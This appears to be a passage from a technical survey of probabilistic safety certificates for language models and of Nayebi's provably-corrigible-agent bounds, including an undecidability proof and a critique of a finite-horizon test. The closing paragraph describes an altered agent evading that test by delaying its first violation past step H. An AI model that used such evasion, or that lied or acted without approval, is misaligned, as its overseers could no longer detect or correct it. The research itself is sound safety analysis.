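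A developer could use these forecasts to anticipate a problem that testing hasn't yet revealed, but they don't set a limit on risk. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, supports the formula only under certain conditions and for large enough n. The forecasts also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues consider adversaries who don't adapt, so the forecasts don't cover a user who refines a failed prompt.

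### Certificates for language models

A certificate gives a limit with a stated confidence, instead of a best estimate. The simplest kind counts each response as a pass or a failure. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of certifying that a response to a prompt from a "distribution of harm-eliciting prompts" is safe with probability at least 0.99. According to the paper, earlier certifiers compute such limits with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is the holdout formula from an earlier section with the error split between a lower and an upper limit. At 95% confidence, 368 safe responses out of 368 are enough to support this claim. *GenCtrl* has the same number because its calculation also divides the 5% in two.

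Such a result depends on two sources of chance, which prompt arrives and which answer the model samples. *BEAVER* (2025) removes the second by computing definite bounds on the probability of a violation for each prompt. This is possible in principle because a model computes the exact probability of every next token. If the violating answers found so far have a total probability of 20% and the acceptable ones 70%, the true probability of a violation is between 20% and 30%.

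Claims about a whole distribution of prompts remain statistical. *BEAVER* tested models on requests combined with adversarial system prompts from a prepared collection. (A *system prompt* contains the operator's standing instructions to the model.) On a task about leaking email addresses, the intervals for five models overlapped, so the test couldn't show that any of them leaked less than the others. On a secure-coding task, it certified that every model was unsafe on at least 27% of the prompts, and Llama-3.3-70B on at least 46%.

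*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also aims to formally bound the probability of harmful output. It criticises earlier work for focusing on the choice of prompt instead of the model's randomness, and for offering estimates without guarantees. It notes that the probability of harmful output is rarely exactly 0.

Developers often use a second model, a *judge*, to decide whether a response is harmful. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a sample of prompts and responses to certify a limit on a judge's average error. The limit holds for a whole class of judges at once, so a developer can choose one after seeing the sample. The sampled distribution can include adversarial prompts and conversations with several turns.

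Average error can be a poor measure of safety when harm is rare. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that approves everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The certificate is useful only if the sample or the scoring gives harmful cases more weight.

The certificate also requires that the first model's weights, its method of choosing tokens, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts all stay the same. A developer who edits the system prompt therefore needs a new certificate. A bit flip in the weights would break the same assumption, but it might go unnoticed.

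### Agents that an adversary may have altered

An agent takes actions over many steps, such as running programs or starting copies of itself. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design for *corrigible* agents, which accept correction and shutdown. The agent pursues five goals in strict order of priority, with deference to humans first and its task last. Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step within T rounds. The bound multiplies the errors in learning and planning by a factor that includes

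1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one round later. For γ = 0.9, this sum is about 17 for 10 rounds and 340,000 for 100. Over long horizons, the bound is therefore informative only if the errors are extremely small.

The bound also assumes that the agent still has the five goals. An adversary who gains access could overwrite them, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check an arbitrary altered agent. Let B be a violation of corrigibility, and define

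EVERBAD = { (A, E) : Pr(agent A in environment E ever does B) > 0 }

Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the pair belongs to this set. The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine for every other program whether it eventually stops (the *halting problem*).

1. Assume that a perfect checker for EVERBAD exists.
2. For any program P, build an agent that runs P and does nothing else. If P stops, the agent does B.
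3. The agent does B exactly when P stops, so the checker's answer reveals whether P stops.
4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Nayebi extends this to oversight schemes such as debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. A more powerful checking tool doesn't help if the agents can use it too, because the halting problem then reappears at a higher level.

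The theorem rules out a method that works for all agents, but many particular agents can still be proven safe. For example, the system x' = x/2 + w from the first section never leaves its interval. The proof also applies only to agents with unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory has finitely many states, so in a finite environment a checker could in principle examine them all, but in practice there would be far too many.

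### The finite-horizon test

Nayebi next limits the question to a horizon of H steps. An agent now counts as safe if

Pr(agent A in environment E does B within H steps) = 0

The paper states that a randomised algorithm can decide this in polynomial time, with probability at least 2/3 of being right in every case. The test in the proof runs the agent N times and records 1 for each run with a violation and 0 for each run without. It adds random noise to each record to protect privacy, averages the results, and answers "safe" if the average is below 1/4.

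This test doesn't check the stated property. An agent that violates corrigibility once in 100 runs isn't safe by the definition, which requires a probability of 0. But its average will be close to 0.01, far below the threshold of 1/4, so it will normally pass the test. Given enough runs, even an agent that fails a fifth of the time will usually pass.

The error bound in the proof is also too loose for the threshold. It ensures only that the average is probably within 1/2 of the true probability, so it guarantees rejection only for agents that fail at least three quarters of the time. A perfectly safe agent could still be rejected, because an average of 0.4 would be within the allowed error.

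Lowering the threshold or adding more runs would not make the claim hold in general. An agent could set the variables of a logical formula to true or false at random and do B if they satisfy the formula. Its violation probability would be 0 exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast randomised test that worked for every agent could therefore solve all NP problems efficiently, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

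Sampling can support the weaker claim that the probability of a violation within H steps is below some positive limit. Without added noise, 299 runs with no violation show with 95% confidence that this probability is below 1%. The noise makes this much harder because it can mask a single violation. With the least noise that Nayebi's privacy condition allows, distinguishing a violation probability of 1% from 0 with 95% reliability takes about 216,000 runs.

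A finite horizon also lets an adversary evade the test. Nayebi has in mind horizons of thousands of tokens, the length of current safety evaluations. If an altered agent always waits until step H + 1 to commit its first violation, its probability of a violation within H steps is exactly 0, so it meets the definition of a safe agent.
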